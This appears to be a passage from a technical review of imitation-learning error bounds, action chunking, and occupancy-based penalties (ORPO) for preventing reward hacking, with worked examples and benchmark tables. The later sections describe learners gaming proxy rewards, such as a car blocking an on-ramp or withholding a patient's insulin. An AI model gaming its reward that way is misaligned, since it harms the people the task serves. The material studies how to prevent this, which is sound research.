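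All the steps of a ride thus share a single error budget. This doesn't make a learner with a given per-step error rate any safer. A rider who errs on average once in 1,000 steps still spoils 63% of 1,000-step rides. The result is that the number of demonstrations needed to make spoiled rides rare need not grow with the length of the ride.

### Where the square went

The new bound is consistent with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, because their demonstrator may follow a different rule at every step. A ride of 1,000 steps can then involve 1,000 separate policies, and seeing the correct turn at a junction at step 400 gives no information about the correct turn there at step 401. If K₁ policies are possible at each step, there are K = K₁ᵀ in all, so log K = T log K₁, which restores the missing factor of T.

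The scale of the reward accounts for another factor. If the rider receives a single reward of 1 for finishing, then R = 1. If every step can earn 1, then R = T. Leaving out constants and the term for δ, the bounds are:

| | Same policy at every step | Separate policy for every step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most 1 | log K / n | T · log K₁ / n |
| Reward of up to 1 per step | T · log K / n | T² · log K₁ / n |

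Suppose each of the 50 states in the example has two actions. To limit the loss to 100 steps out of 1,000 with 95% confidence, the formula requires 377 demonstrations if the demonstrator uses one policy throughout, and about 347,000 if it may use a different policy at every step. Most learned policies use the same network at every step, so the left column usually applies.

The older analysis gets a T² bound even for a single shared policy because it multiplies two worst cases. The per-step error rate is highest when a few rides are wrong from start to finish, and the damage per error is highest when a single wrong action at the start ruins a ride. Each can happen, but a ride that is wrong at every step loses no more than one ruined at the start.

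Some of the remaining difference arises because papers count data in different units. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard requirement for imitating one demonstrator as S/((1−γ)²ε) recorded state-action pairs, where ε is the permitted gap in total reward. This is quadratic in the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). But a trajectory of that length supplies 1/(1−γ) pairs, so the number of trajectories required is linear in the horizon.

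Linear growth in T is the best possible when every step can earn a reward. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every algorithm loses at least a constant times T/n. Knowing the dynamics doesn't help, nor does asking the demonstrator for labels, even though a single wrong action reduces the total reward by at most 1. DAgger can still reduce the loss when each step has its own policy, because u then replaces R in the bound.

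Demonstrators that act at random are harder to imitate. The bound then contains a term of order √(σ²·log K/n), where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect its total reward. σ² can be as large as T², and then the number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss below a fixed number of steps grows with T². Rajaraman and colleagues obtained a faster rate of 1/n for such demonstrators, but only for the loss averaged over many possible data sets. A learner that happens to copy the demonstrator's better choices too often outperforms the demonstrator, which offsets some of the losses in the average. Foster and colleagues show that no algorithm can achieve the faster rate reliably on a single data set.

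The result also depends heavily on the demonstrator's policy being among the candidates. If the best candidate still errs at a rate of ε per step, the loss can again be as high as RTε. Foster and colleagues avoid the factor T only by assuming that some candidate is close to the demonstrator in the chi-squared divergence between whole trajectories, which is a much stronger condition for a long task. They also construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated rule, but a simple second action corrects any mistake. DAgger learns the simple correction from a few episodes, while cloning has to learn the complicated rule.

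### Longer tasks in practice

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training cloned policies on tasks of different lengths. They scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's total reward stayed the same. The learner's network had the same design as the demonstrator's, so an exact copy was possible.

For the simulated walking robot Walker2d and the Atari game Beamrider, they varied the length from 50 to 500 steps. The gap in reward hardly changed for Walker2d and shrank slightly for Beamrider. They suggest that longer demonstrations helped in Beamrider because these contain more recorded actions.

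The gap did grow in two other tasks. In one, a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, and in the other, a car had to avoid obstacles on a grid. Longer versions of these tasks need a more complex policy, so log K should increase too. To check this, the researchers measured the size of the weights in the demonstrator's network as a rough indicator of complexity. The weights grew strongly with length for the brackets and only slightly for the car, in line with the gaps in reward. But this indicator was chosen to explain a result that departs from the main prediction, so it is weaker evidence than the prediction itself.

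The Walker2d result appears to conflict with the experiment by Xu and colleagues, where cloning did much worse on the same robot at longer horizons. The amount of data probably explains the difference. Xu and colleagues used three demonstrations, which leaves the bound too loose to guarantee anything, while Foster and colleagues used up to hundreds of trajectories and lengthened them along with the task.

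### When no action is ever exactly right

The argument about spoiled rides requires the learner to choose exactly the demonstrator's action at every step. This is possible when the choice is between left and right. But if the action is a steering angle, the demonstrator may turn the handlebars by 10 degrees and the learner by 10.01, which counts as a disagreement. Every ride is then spoiled at the first step, so the bound is useless.

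*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) makes this precise. Suppose a demonstrator's action is an unknown function of a single number between 0 and 1, and the function never changes faster than its input. From n exact examples, a learner can estimate the function to within about 1/n, but in the worst case the learner's probability of matching the action exactly is zero. TV and Hellinger distance are at their maximum for any two fixed actions that differ, however slightly. Rounding the angles to the nearest degree would make exact matches possible again, but the rounding errors could compound.

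A useful bound must therefore depend on how *large* the learner's errors are. In a stable system, the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. If the system remains stable with the learner in control, small errors stay small, and the total cost is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the demonstrator's states. But a learner that doesn't know the dynamics can't be sure of keeping the system stable.

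### How copying can destabilize a stable system

Simchowitz and colleagues demonstrate this with two systems that look the same in the recordings. In a numerical version of their construction, the state consists of two numbers, x and y, and the action adds uₓ to the first and u_y to the second. The next state is

system 1: 1.2x + 0.3y + uₓ and −0.3x + 0.6y + u_y

system 2: −0.95x + 0.3y + uₓ and 0.6y + u_y

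Both systems return to zero if left alone. System 1 does so despite the factor of 1.2, because x reduces y, and y then pulls x back.

In the recordings, x is always zero. In both systems, the demonstrator's action is uₓ = −0.3y and u_y = 0, which keeps x at zero while y shrinks by 40% per step. The systems and the demonstrator's actions differ only when x is not zero. The demonstrator would then set uₓ to −1.2x − 0.3y in system 1 and 0.95x − 0.3y in system 2, which would return x to zero in one step in each system.

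A smooth policy that fits the recordings has to behave approximately like uₓ = ax − 0.3y near zero, where a is a number the recordings don't determine. The term −0.3y cancels the influence of y on x, which is what made system 1 stable without control. Each step then multiplies a small deviation in x by 1.2 + a in system 1 and by −0.95 + a in system 2. These factors are always 2.15 apart, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1. The best compromise is a = −0.125, which gives 1.075 and −1.075. The deviation then grows by 7.5% per step in either system, or about 1,400-fold in 100 steps.

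The full proof adds a second region where the demonstrator's action is a complicated function that the learner can only approximate, and errors there cause the initial deviation in x. The theorem covers smooth policies that are deterministic or have the same random noise in every state. For any algorithm that produces such policies, there is a task on which its cost is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the demonstrator's states, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. 1.05ᵀ is about 131 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

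The result holds for any algorithm, including cloning, inverse reinforcement learning without further practice, and offline reinforcement learning with a known reward. If the system is unstable when left alone, the growth factor can be 2ᵀ whatever type of policy is used.

Exponential growth means that an error too small to see in a validation test can become large before the task ends, although the total cost still can't exceed the maximum for the task. Recoverability doesn't prevent this. The demonstrator in the example could correct any deviation in a single step, but the learner still fails because the recordings contain no deviations for the demonstrator to correct. One DAgger label for a state with nonzero x would reveal which system the learner was in.

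In simulations of the hard system, which was designed to make cloning fail, cloned policies performed worse when run as training went on, even as their error on held-out recordings fell. Random actions led to larger deviations at first, but these did not build up over time, and in the end random actions did better than every learned policy. Cloning's good results on Walker2d show that continuous actions don't always cause these problems.

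### Executing several actions per decision, and adding noise

A learner can avoid the theorem's conclusion in several ways. One is to use a policy with memory, because comparing the last two states would let the learner identify which system it is in. Another is *action chunking*, a common practice in robotics, in which the learner predicts a sequence of actions and executes several of them before observing the state again.

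Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyze chunking as a remedy for compounding error in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. While a chunk of actions is running, the learner doesn't react to its own deviations, so it can't amplify them. If the uncontrolled system is stable, the deviations shrink, and during a long enough chunk they shrink by more than the next decision can enlarge them. In the simulations of Simchowitz and colleagues, policies that executed four or eight actions at a time avoided exponential growth. If the uncontrolled system is unstable, however, deviations can grow during a chunk, and the learner can't correct them until it ends.

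The second remedy that Zhang and colleagues analyze is to add noise during some demonstrations, much as DART does. The noise produces examples of recovery in the directions where errors are most likely to grow. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a related result for cloning without chunks. If the demonstrator's policy keeps the system stable and the states it visits are spread smoothly in every direction, the cost grows only in proportion to T. The two-system example fails this condition because its states all lie on the line x = 0.

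### A test of why chunking works

Chunking was already standard in robotics before these proofs appeared, and researchers often justified it as a way to reduce compounding error. In August 2026, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested this explanation against the possibility that executing a long chunk helps mainly by committing the robot to a plan it would otherwise forget. Most robot policies see only the latest one or two camera images, whereas human demonstrators remember what they have been doing.

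Suppose a demonstrator always pauses for exactly 16 steps before picking up a part, and every image during the pause looks the same. A cloned policy without memory can at best learn to end the pause with a probability of 1/16 at each step. Its pauses last 16 steps on average, but about one in 22 lasts more than 48. Neither per-step action divergence nor occupancy-measure divergence detects this difference if it is computed from the current image alone, because the action probabilities and the average time spent in the pause both match.

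Zeng and colleagues trained policies on four simulated tasks: attaching a table leg, pushing a T-shaped block, inserting a gear and completing a series of kitchen chores. Each policy predicted 15 actions from two images, and the researchers varied how many of those actions it executed before receiving new images. They compared policies trained on human demonstrations with policies trained on demonstrations by programs that used only the information available to the learner.

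With human demonstrations, success was highest in all four tasks when the robot executed an intermediate number of actions at a time. With the programs, success was highest with a single action at a time and fell almost steadily as the number increased. People and programs may differ in ways other than memory, so a further comparison in the table-leg task added hidden plans, pauses of up to 16 steps and repeated alignment movements to the program's behavior. These additions restored the advantage of executing more actions at a time. Policies that looked too often hovered over the leg or realigned it repeatedly without ever inserting it.

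The researchers then tried to reduce compounding error directly in the table-leg task. If compounding error were the main reason for executing several actions in a row, reducing it should have made executing fewer more attractive.

| Change | Demonstrator without memory | Demonstrator with memory |
|---|---|---|
| From 100 to 200 demonstrations | Best number of actions fell from 4 to 1 | Not the main comparison |
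| From 200 to 1,000 demonstrations | Slight shift toward shorter execution | Slight shift toward shorter execution |
| Three rounds of HG-DAgger, with 40 corrections each | Slight shift toward shorter execution | No noticeable shift |

Compounding error therefore mattered when data was scarce, as Zhang and colleagues would predict, but much less with 200 demonstrations. HG-DAgger corrected many failed insertions but not the endless hovering. This test is less clean than it looks, because the corrections came from the same demonstrator and contained the same hidden plans. Both interventions also covered only one task, and Zeng and colleagues expect the other tasks to behave the same way but do not show it.

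The results of Zeng and colleagues also disagree with an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which longer execution helped on a tool-hanging task even though the demonstrator had no memory. Zeng and colleagues hypothesize that the policy in that experiment had too little training data, or that keeping only the successful demonstrations from a program that succeeded about 70% of the time made the demonstrator appear to use information the learner lacked.

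If missing memory is the problem, giving the policy more images should remove the need to execute many actions in a row. With 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, the best number of actions fell from six with two images to one or two with 16 or 20 images. With 1,000 demonstrations by the program with hidden plans, policies given 12 to 20 images that executed fewer than four actions succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best policy given only two images. The improvement is small, but executing fewer actions also lets the policy react sooner to unexpected events.

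The same shift occurred on two real tasks for a two-armed robot: tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight plastic bag. Going from two images to eight lowered the best number of actions from eight to two and raised the success rate, though each setting had only 20 trials.

Giving a policy more images brings back the problem seen with the braking car, because a policy that sees its recent past can learn to repeat it. For the table leg, the gear and the real robot tasks, Zeng and colleagues used separate networks for recent and older images. During training, they hid the output of the recent-image network from the policy 30% of the time so that the policy could not rely on the latest images alone. With only 200 demonstrations by the program with hidden plans, policies with many images still did worse when they executed fewer than four actions at a time,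 so the use of memory also has to be learned from data.

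## 2023 to 2025: the theoretical case for penalizing visited states instead of actions

An imitator aims to do as well as the demonstrator. To do better, the learner also needs a reward that distinguishes improvements from other changes, and that reward is rarely exactly right. For example, a courier firm may want fast, safe deliveries but measure only speed. Maximizing such a *proxy reward* can lead to reward hacking, and a common precaution is to penalize divergence from a reference policy.

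Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this penalty should compare the two policies' visited states instead of their actions. They presented the idea at a workshop in 2023, released a full paper in 2024, and published a heavily revised version in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

The 2024 paper relies on the result that the returns of two policies can't differ by more than the TV between their occupancy measures. If every policy that exploits the proxy loses more than some amount C of true return, limiting the occupancy divergence to C rules out all of them. The designer doesn't know C, although the paper argues that it is often large. A more basic weakness is that the bound applies equally to gains and losses. If the TV is 0.3, the true return may have risen or fallen by as much as 0.3, so the bound can't guarantee that optimizing the proxy improves the true return. The 2025 version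 adds an assumption about the proxy and uses it to derive a guaranteed improvement.

### A proxy that is right where the reference policy goes

The assumption is that the proxy and the true reward are correlated over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Let x be the proxy reward and y the true reward, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy's occupancy measure μ_ref. The proxy is *r-correlated* if

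r = Σₛ,ₐ μ_ref(s, a) · x(s, a) · y(s, a)

and r is above zero. *Reward hacking*, in this definition, happens when a policy optimized for an r-correlated proxy earns a lower true return than the reference policy.

Suppose every ride starts at a junction where the courier chooses one of three routes and then stays on it. Every step, including the one at the junction, earns the reward for the chosen route.

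| Route | Speed (proxy reward) | True reward | Share of the reference policy's rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy track | 0 | 0 | 49.5% |
| Towpath | 1 | 1 | 49.5% |
| Through a playground | 2 | −1 | 1% |

A learner that maximizes speed always takes the playground route, and the true return falls from 0.485 to −1. Someone who checked the speed measurements against recordings of the reference policy's rides would probably still be satisfied with them, because the two rewards agree on 99% of those rides and their correlation is 0.83.

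The definition compares a policy's true return with the reference policy's, not with the best possible return. A courier who raised the true return only from 0.485 to 0.5 would not be hacking the reward, even though 1 was possible. The standard is therefore easy to meet when the reference policy is poor. The correlation also gives no information about places the reference policy never visits, where the two rewards may differ by any amount.

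### A guaranteed gain in true reward

Let G_proxy and G_true be the learner's gains over the reference policy in proxy and true return, measured in standard deviations of each reward under the reference policy. Write χ² for the chi-squared divergence of the learner's state-action occupancy from the reference policy's. The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues (Theorem 5.1) is

G_true ≥ (1/r) · ( G_proxy − √((1−r²) · χ²) )

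A proxy gain therefore guarantees a true gain if it is large enough relative to the change in occupancy. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.4 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.25, the true gain is at least (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.125. With a divergence of 4, the lower bound is −1.0, so the true return might still have risen but could have fallen by as much as one standard deviation.

The proof uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which states that the average of a product is at most the product of the root-mean-square sizes of its factors. Let w = μ/μ_ref, where μ is the learner's occupancy measure. As with the correction ratio in DICE methods, weighting the reference policy's pairs by w gives averages over the learner's pairs. Since x and y average zero under the reference policy,

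G_proxy − r · G_true = average over μ_ref of (w − 1)(x − ry)

The average of (w−1)² is χ² by definition. The average of (x − ry)² is 1 − 2r² + r², or 1 − r², because x and y have variance 1 and correlation r. Cauchy-Schwarz therefore limits the right-hand side to at most √(χ² · (1−r²)), and rearranging gives the theorem. The term x − ry is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. The learner can gain from it only by changing how often it visits different state-action pairs, and χ² measures the size of that change.

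The theorem's lower bound can also serve as an objective to optimize. Maximizing it is equivalent to maximizing the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1−r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. At the junction, the best policy under this objective takes the towpath on about 94% of rides and the playground route on 6%. Its true return is 0.89, compared with 0.485 for the reference policy. Some reward hacking remains in the 6%, but the policy gains more by avoiding the muddy track than it loses to the hacking.

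Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the lowest true return that any r-correlated reward could give a policy. In the same units, their result is

G_true ≥ r · G_proxy − √(1−r²) · √(χ² − G_proxy²)

The formula follows from splitting the true reward into r times the proxy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The first part turns a proxy gain into a true gain of r · G_proxy. Only the remainder can reduce this gain, and its effect depends only on the part of the occupancy change that is uncorrelated with the proxy, which is why the formula subtracts G_proxy² from χ². The table compares the bounds for r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 0.4.

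| Chi-squared divergence | Bound from Theorem 5.1 | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.14 |
| 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.86 |

The divergence is at least 0.16, the square of the proxy gain. The exact formula is higher than the bound in Theorem 5.1 everywhere except at zero, where they are equal. It therefore guarantees larger improvements, but only where Theorem 5.1 already guarantees some.

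### Why chi-squared instead of KL

The 2024 paper penalized the KL divergence between occupancy measures. The difference from chi-squared is easiest to see when both are averages over the state-action pairs that the learner visits:

KL = average of log w

χ² = average of (w − 1)

If the learner visits a state-action pair twice as often as the reference policy does, the pair counts as 0.7 in the average that defines KL divergence and as 1 in the average that defines chi-squared divergence. If the learner visits it a thousand times as often, the values are 6.9 and 999. Chi-squared therefore gives much more weight to pairs that are rare under the reference policy, where the correlation between the rewards is least reassuring.

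Suppose the reference policy spends a millionth of its time in the canal and the learner spends a thousandth. The KL divergence is only 0.006, but the χ² divergence is 1.0. If the true reward is 0 on the path and negative in the water, the learner loses one standard deviation of true reward, measured under the reference policy, which is the largest loss possible at that χ² divergence. The average loss is 0.001 per step if the reward in the water is −1, which few people would notice, but it is 1 per step if the reward there is −1,000.

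Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result about this weakness of KL. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, then some other distribution has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The proof raises the total probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. These rewards then contribute at least c to the average, however high the threshold, while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows.

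For instance, suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³. For any large t, raising that probability to 1/t increases the average reward by about 1.5.

| Threshold t | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000027 | 1,000,000 |

A KL penalty barely increases with this change, while a chi-squared penalty grows with the threshold. If the extreme rewards are errors in the proxy, the learner can collect them with almost no increase in KL and without improving anything. Kwa and colleagues note that this applies to KL between state occupancies as well as between actions, so penalizing occupancy instead of actions doesn't solve the problem.

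The chi-squared guarantee in Theorem 5.1 also doesn't apply if the probability of extreme rewards falls so slowly that the variance of the reward is infinite, because the correlation r is then undefined. KL works better when rewards are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that the possible rise in average reward then goes to zero along with the KL divergence. When rewards are between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality also limits any loss of true return.

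At the junction, the KL penalty works, but less well than the theorem's chi-squared penalty. Whatever the KL weight, the policy that maximizes the penalized speed has a true return of at most 0.69, compared with 0.89 for chi-squared. A KL penalty strong enough to keep the courier out of the playground also keeps many rides on the muddy track. The weight matters for chi-squared too. With a third of the recommended weight, the policy that maximizes the penalized speed sends every ride through the playground. The penalty uses the square root of χ², which grows only about in proportion to the size of a large shift, so a penalty too weak to stop the shift early may not stop it at all.

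### The case against penalizing actions

Besides showing that an occupancy penalty can work, Laidlaw and colleagues try to show that an action penalty cannot. In Proposition 3.1 of the 2024 paper, they prove that in some environments a tiny action divergence is enough to lose nearly all the true return, while reaching the best policy requires an arbitrarily large action divergence.

The construction has two states, which in the towpath example are behind a gate and on the path. Every ride starts behind the gate, where waiting earns nothing. Going through the gate earns 1 and puts the rider on the path for good. Each step on the path earns 1 if the rider rings the bell, because people are walking there, and 0.95 otherwise. The discount factor γ is 0.9995. The reference policy goes through the gate with probability 0.01 per step and, once on the path, rings the bell with probability 0.01 per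 step. Its return is 0.91.

A learner that never goes through the gate has a return of 0. Yet its average per-step KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.01, because the reference policy waits 99% of the time. The best policy goes through at once and always rings, and its average KL is 4.6. That figure would grow without bound if the reference policy rang less and less often. So any cap on average KL that excludes the first learner also excludes the best policy.

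The result is correct but weaker than it looks, because it concerns only the *exact* optimum. A learner that goes through the gate at once and otherwise copies the reference policy achieves nearly half the available improvement, with a return of 0.95 and an average KL of 0.0023. A strict limit on action divergence therefore still leaves room to improve. However, a limit of 0.0023 is not safe, because it also allows a learner that goes through the gate with a probability of only 0.001 per step and has a return of 0.63.

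Second, state-action occupancy doesn't do much better in this example. The TV between the occupancies of the best policy and the reference policy is 0.99, because the best policy always rings and the reference policy rarely does. For the learner that never goes through the gate, it is 0.95. Any limit on this divergence loose enough to allow the best policy would also allow the worst one. State-only occupancy ranks the policies correctly, at 0.05 and 0.95, but can't account for the reward from ringing. Occupancy removes the first problem, since a small divergence always means a small loss, but leaves the second, that a large improvement may require a large divergence.

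The 2025 version has a broader negative result (Theorem A.5). Once the form of the action penalty is fixed, one can construct a four-state environment, with a suitable discount factor, in which that penalty gives no useful guarantee. The junction example also has four states, the junction and the three routes, and it shows how a long horizon can defeat an action penalty. The courier makes only one choice per ride, so always taking the playground route adds 4.6 nats of KL at the first step and nothing afterwards, while the proxy reward accumulates for the whole ride.

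| Discount factor γ | Average per-step KL | Discounted sum of per-step KLs | Chi-squared divergence of occupancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.046 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 0.0046 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.9999 | 0.00046 | 4.6 | 99 |

If the weight on the average is fixed, the penalty shrinks toward zero as γ approaches 1, while the gain in speed stays the same. Once γ is close enough to 1, the best policy under the penalized objective takes the playground route on almost every ride.

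The third column, however, doesn't shrink. Both negative results concern the *average* action divergence, including the factor 1−γ, and in the 2025 theorem the discount factor is chosen only after the penalty is fixed, so neither result rules out a penalty that grows with the horizon. A designer usually knows the discount factor before training and can multiply the penalty's weight by the effective horizon. This turns the average into the sum, which by the chain rule for trajectories is at least as large as the KL divergence between occupancies. In the gate example, the learner that never goes through has an average KL of 0.01 but a sum of 20 nats. More generally, if the loss of return in that construction is at least 1−δ, the sum is at least 2/δ.

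Such a penalty can even give a guarantee like Theorem 5.1, although a very demanding one. Suppose the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' action probabilities is at most c in every state. The ratios of action probabilities multiply along a trajectory, so over T steps the chi-squared divergence between whole trajectories is at most

(1 + c)ᵀ − 1

As with KL, the divergence between occupancy measures can't exceed the divergence between trajectories. With c = 0.01, the limit is 1.7 for 100 steps and about 21,000 for 1,000. Keeping the limit at 0.25, the value in the earlier example, over 1,000 steps requires c to be at most 0.00022 in every state, whether or not the state matters. Action penalties can be made safe, but often only by forbidding almost every change. The stronger argument for occupancy penalties is therefore that they allow more useful changes for the same guarantee.

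### Where the guarantee runs out

Theorem 5.1 assumes that the learner never visits a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits. Without this condition, χ² is infinite. This is appropriate because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the correlation does not restrict the true reward on such pairs, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad.

Places that the reference policy visits rarely are almost as restricted. If it spends a share q of its time in a place and the learner spends a much larger share f there, this alone adds about f²/q to χ². With q = 0.0001 and a limit of 0.25 on χ², the learner can spend at most 0.5% of its time there. The guarantee is therefore for learners that improve by choosing more of what already works. Under this limit, a courier could learn to use the towpath more often, but couldn't switch to an excellent new route that the reference policy had tried once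 in 10,000 rides.

The correlation r is also unknown, because calculating it requires the true reward. Overestimating r can invalidate the guarantee. If the designer assumes r = 0.8 but the real value is 0.5, the guaranteed gain of 0.125 in the earlier example becomes a possible loss of 0.07. Liu and colleagues say there is currently no principled way to choose the best value of r.

Even with the right r, the bound can miss real improvements. Laidlaw and colleagues prove (Lemma A.3) that for weak and strong correlations alike, there are environments in which some policy improves the true return but the bound is never above zero for any policy the theorem covers. In their construction for r up to 0.5, the learner can differ from the reference policy in only one state. If we ignore the factor 1/r, which doesn't affect the sign, changing its action probability there by δ adds at most 0.82δ to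 the gain term when r = 0.5, but at least δ to the penalty. The penalty therefore outweighs the gain whatever the size of δ.

The general condition is simple. Let ρ be G_proxy divided by √χ². This is the correlation, over the reference policy's state-action pairs, between the proxy reward and the ratio w. It is 1 if the learner shifts its time exactly in proportion to the proxy reward, and lower if its occupancy also changes in ways unrelated to the proxy. The bound in Theorem 5.1 is above zero only if

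ρ² + r² > 1

With r = 0.8, ρ has to be above 0.6, and with r = 0.3 it has to be above 0.95. In the worked example, ρ is 0.8 when χ² is 0.25 but only 0.2 when χ² is 4.

A learner can't always reach the required ρ, because the environment limits which occupancy measures are possible. Suppose 80% of the variance in the courier's speed comes from the wind, which the courier can't affect. Changes in riding then account for only 20% of the variance, so ρ can't exceed √0.2, or 0.45. With r = 0.8, the bound never guarantees an improvement, even if the courier learns to ride faster and more safely. The wind may also cause much of the correlation between the rewards, since a tailwind improves both. In that case, we can learn little from r about the effect of riding differently.

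A better proof based on the same information couldn't extend the guarantee in Theorem 5.1 past the point where it reaches zero. The exact worst case found by Liu and colleagues reaches zero at the same point, and beyond it some true reward with the same correlation makes the learner no better than the reference policy. Guaranteeing more requires knowing more about the true reward, so Liu and colleagues also study the case where it is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and sharp braking, with unknown weights that are never negative. This excludes many of the strange rewards behind the general worst case, but the resulting guarantee doesn't account for anything missing from the list of features, such as the children in the playground.

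## 2023 to 2026: occupancy penalties tested in simulated environments

To penalize chi-squared divergence, a program must be able to estimate it during training. In a small grid, the program could count visits to each square, but in a traffic simulation almost no exact state occurs twice. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore estimated the divergence with a discriminator, as GAIL does. They compared occupancy penalties with action penalties in four simulated environments where a learner can hack its reward.

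### How ORPO works

The algorithm is called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). In the 2025 version it maximizes the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is the weight of the penalty. Each round has six steps:

1. The learner acts in the environment, and the program records its states and actions.
2. The reference policy does the same for an equal number of trajectories.
3. A discriminator trains to tell the two sets of records apart. Its output d(s, a) estimates log w, where w is the ratio of the learner's occupancy to the reference policy's.
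4. The program estimates χ² as the average of eᵈ − 1 over the learner's records.
5. The program subtracts a penalty from every proxy reward in the learner's records:

   new reward = proxy reward − λ(eᵈ − 1)/√χ²

6. The learner updates its policy on the new rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

The penalty in step 5 is the rate at which λ√χ² rises when the learner spends slightly more time on a state-action pair. Since χ² equals Σ μ²/μ_ref − 1, extra time on a pair raises χ² at the rate 2w and √χ² at the rate w/√χ². Using w − 1 in place of w changes every penalty by the same amount. This doesn't affect which policy is best, because the shares of time add up to 1.

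In the towpath example, the learner is the rider who leaves the path with probability 0.01, and the reference policy is the more careful demonstrator. The ratio w is 5.5 for every step in the water and 0.55 for staying on the path, and √χ² is 1.43. With λ = 0.1, the penalty lowers the learner's reward by 0.32 for each step in the water and raises it by 0.03 for each step of staying on the path. This gives the learner a reason to avoid the canal even if the proxy reward does not account for the water. These amounts change with the policy, so the discriminator must be retrained in every round.

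The 2024 version penalized KL divergence, so step 5 subtracts λd. To penalize state-only occupancy, the program omits the action from the discriminator's input. If there is no trustworthy reference policy, the 2024 paper suggests training a policy without any penalty until it hacks the reward, then training a second policy with a bonus for diverging from the first. Laidlaw and colleagues report that this also prevented reward hacking, although the bonus offers no obvious protection against a hack the first policy didn't find.

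Chi-squared is harder to estimate than KL because the program has to exponentiate the discriminator's output. If the discriminator outputs 10 when the correct value is 5, the estimated ratio is about 22,000 instead of 148. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit the penalty on any single step and leave out the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating chi-squared. Without the limit, numerical errors stopped the training. Making the limit ten times larger or smaller hardly changed the results.

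The limit weakens the link with the theory, which relies on a penalty that keeps growing as a state becomes rarer under the reference policy. In the pandemic experiments the limit was 0.1, slightly more than the proxy reward's standard deviation of 0.08.

ORPO also needs a lot of training. The glucose experiments ran for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each, a total of 50 million steps, which is only feasible in a simulator.

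### Four environments and their loopholes

Three of the environments are established benchmarks for reward hacking. The fourth is a small grid adapted from an earlier collection of AI safety tests.

| Environment | True reward | Proxy reward | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short average commute | Average speed of all cars | A car stops on the on-ramp forever |
| Pandemic | Includes the political cost of restrictions | Leaves out some of that cost | Restrictions that ignore the cost |
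| Glucose | Low health risk for the patient | Low spending on insulin | Saving insulin at the patient's expense |
| Tomato | Watered tomatoes | Tomatoes that appear watered | Standing at a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered |

In the traffic simulation, the learner controls some of the cars that merge onto a highway. If one of its cars blocks the on-ramp, highway traffic never has to slow down for merging cars, so the average speed rises even though the cars behind the blockage wait indefinitely.

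The pandemic learner uses test results to set the lockdown level for a simulated population. The glucose learner gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. In the tomato environment, a robot moves around a grid with walls, and the sprinkler is at the end of a narrow hallway.

The reference policy for traffic is a behavioral clone of a standard model of human driving. The glucose policy clones a conventional insulin controller, and the pandemic policy clones a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that governments used during COVID-19. In these three environments, the learner starts as a copy of the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the tomato reference policy on the true reward, then made 10% of its actions random to leave room for improvement.

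The training settings were adjusted so that a learner without a penalty would hack the reward. This makes sense for a test of prevention, but the experiments therefore don't show how often reward hacking happens.

### Results with the best penalty weight

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each penalty at 7 to 14 weights, with five training runs per weight. For each penalty, the table gives the median true reward at the weight with the highest median. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. The figures for the reference policy, for training without a penalty, and for training on the true reward come from the 2024 paper.

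| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Trained without a penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 2.35 |
| Action penalty, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Action penalty, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| State-only occupancy, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.62 |
| State-only occupancy, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.3 | 9.07 |
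| State-action occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 7.32 |
| State-action occupancy, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

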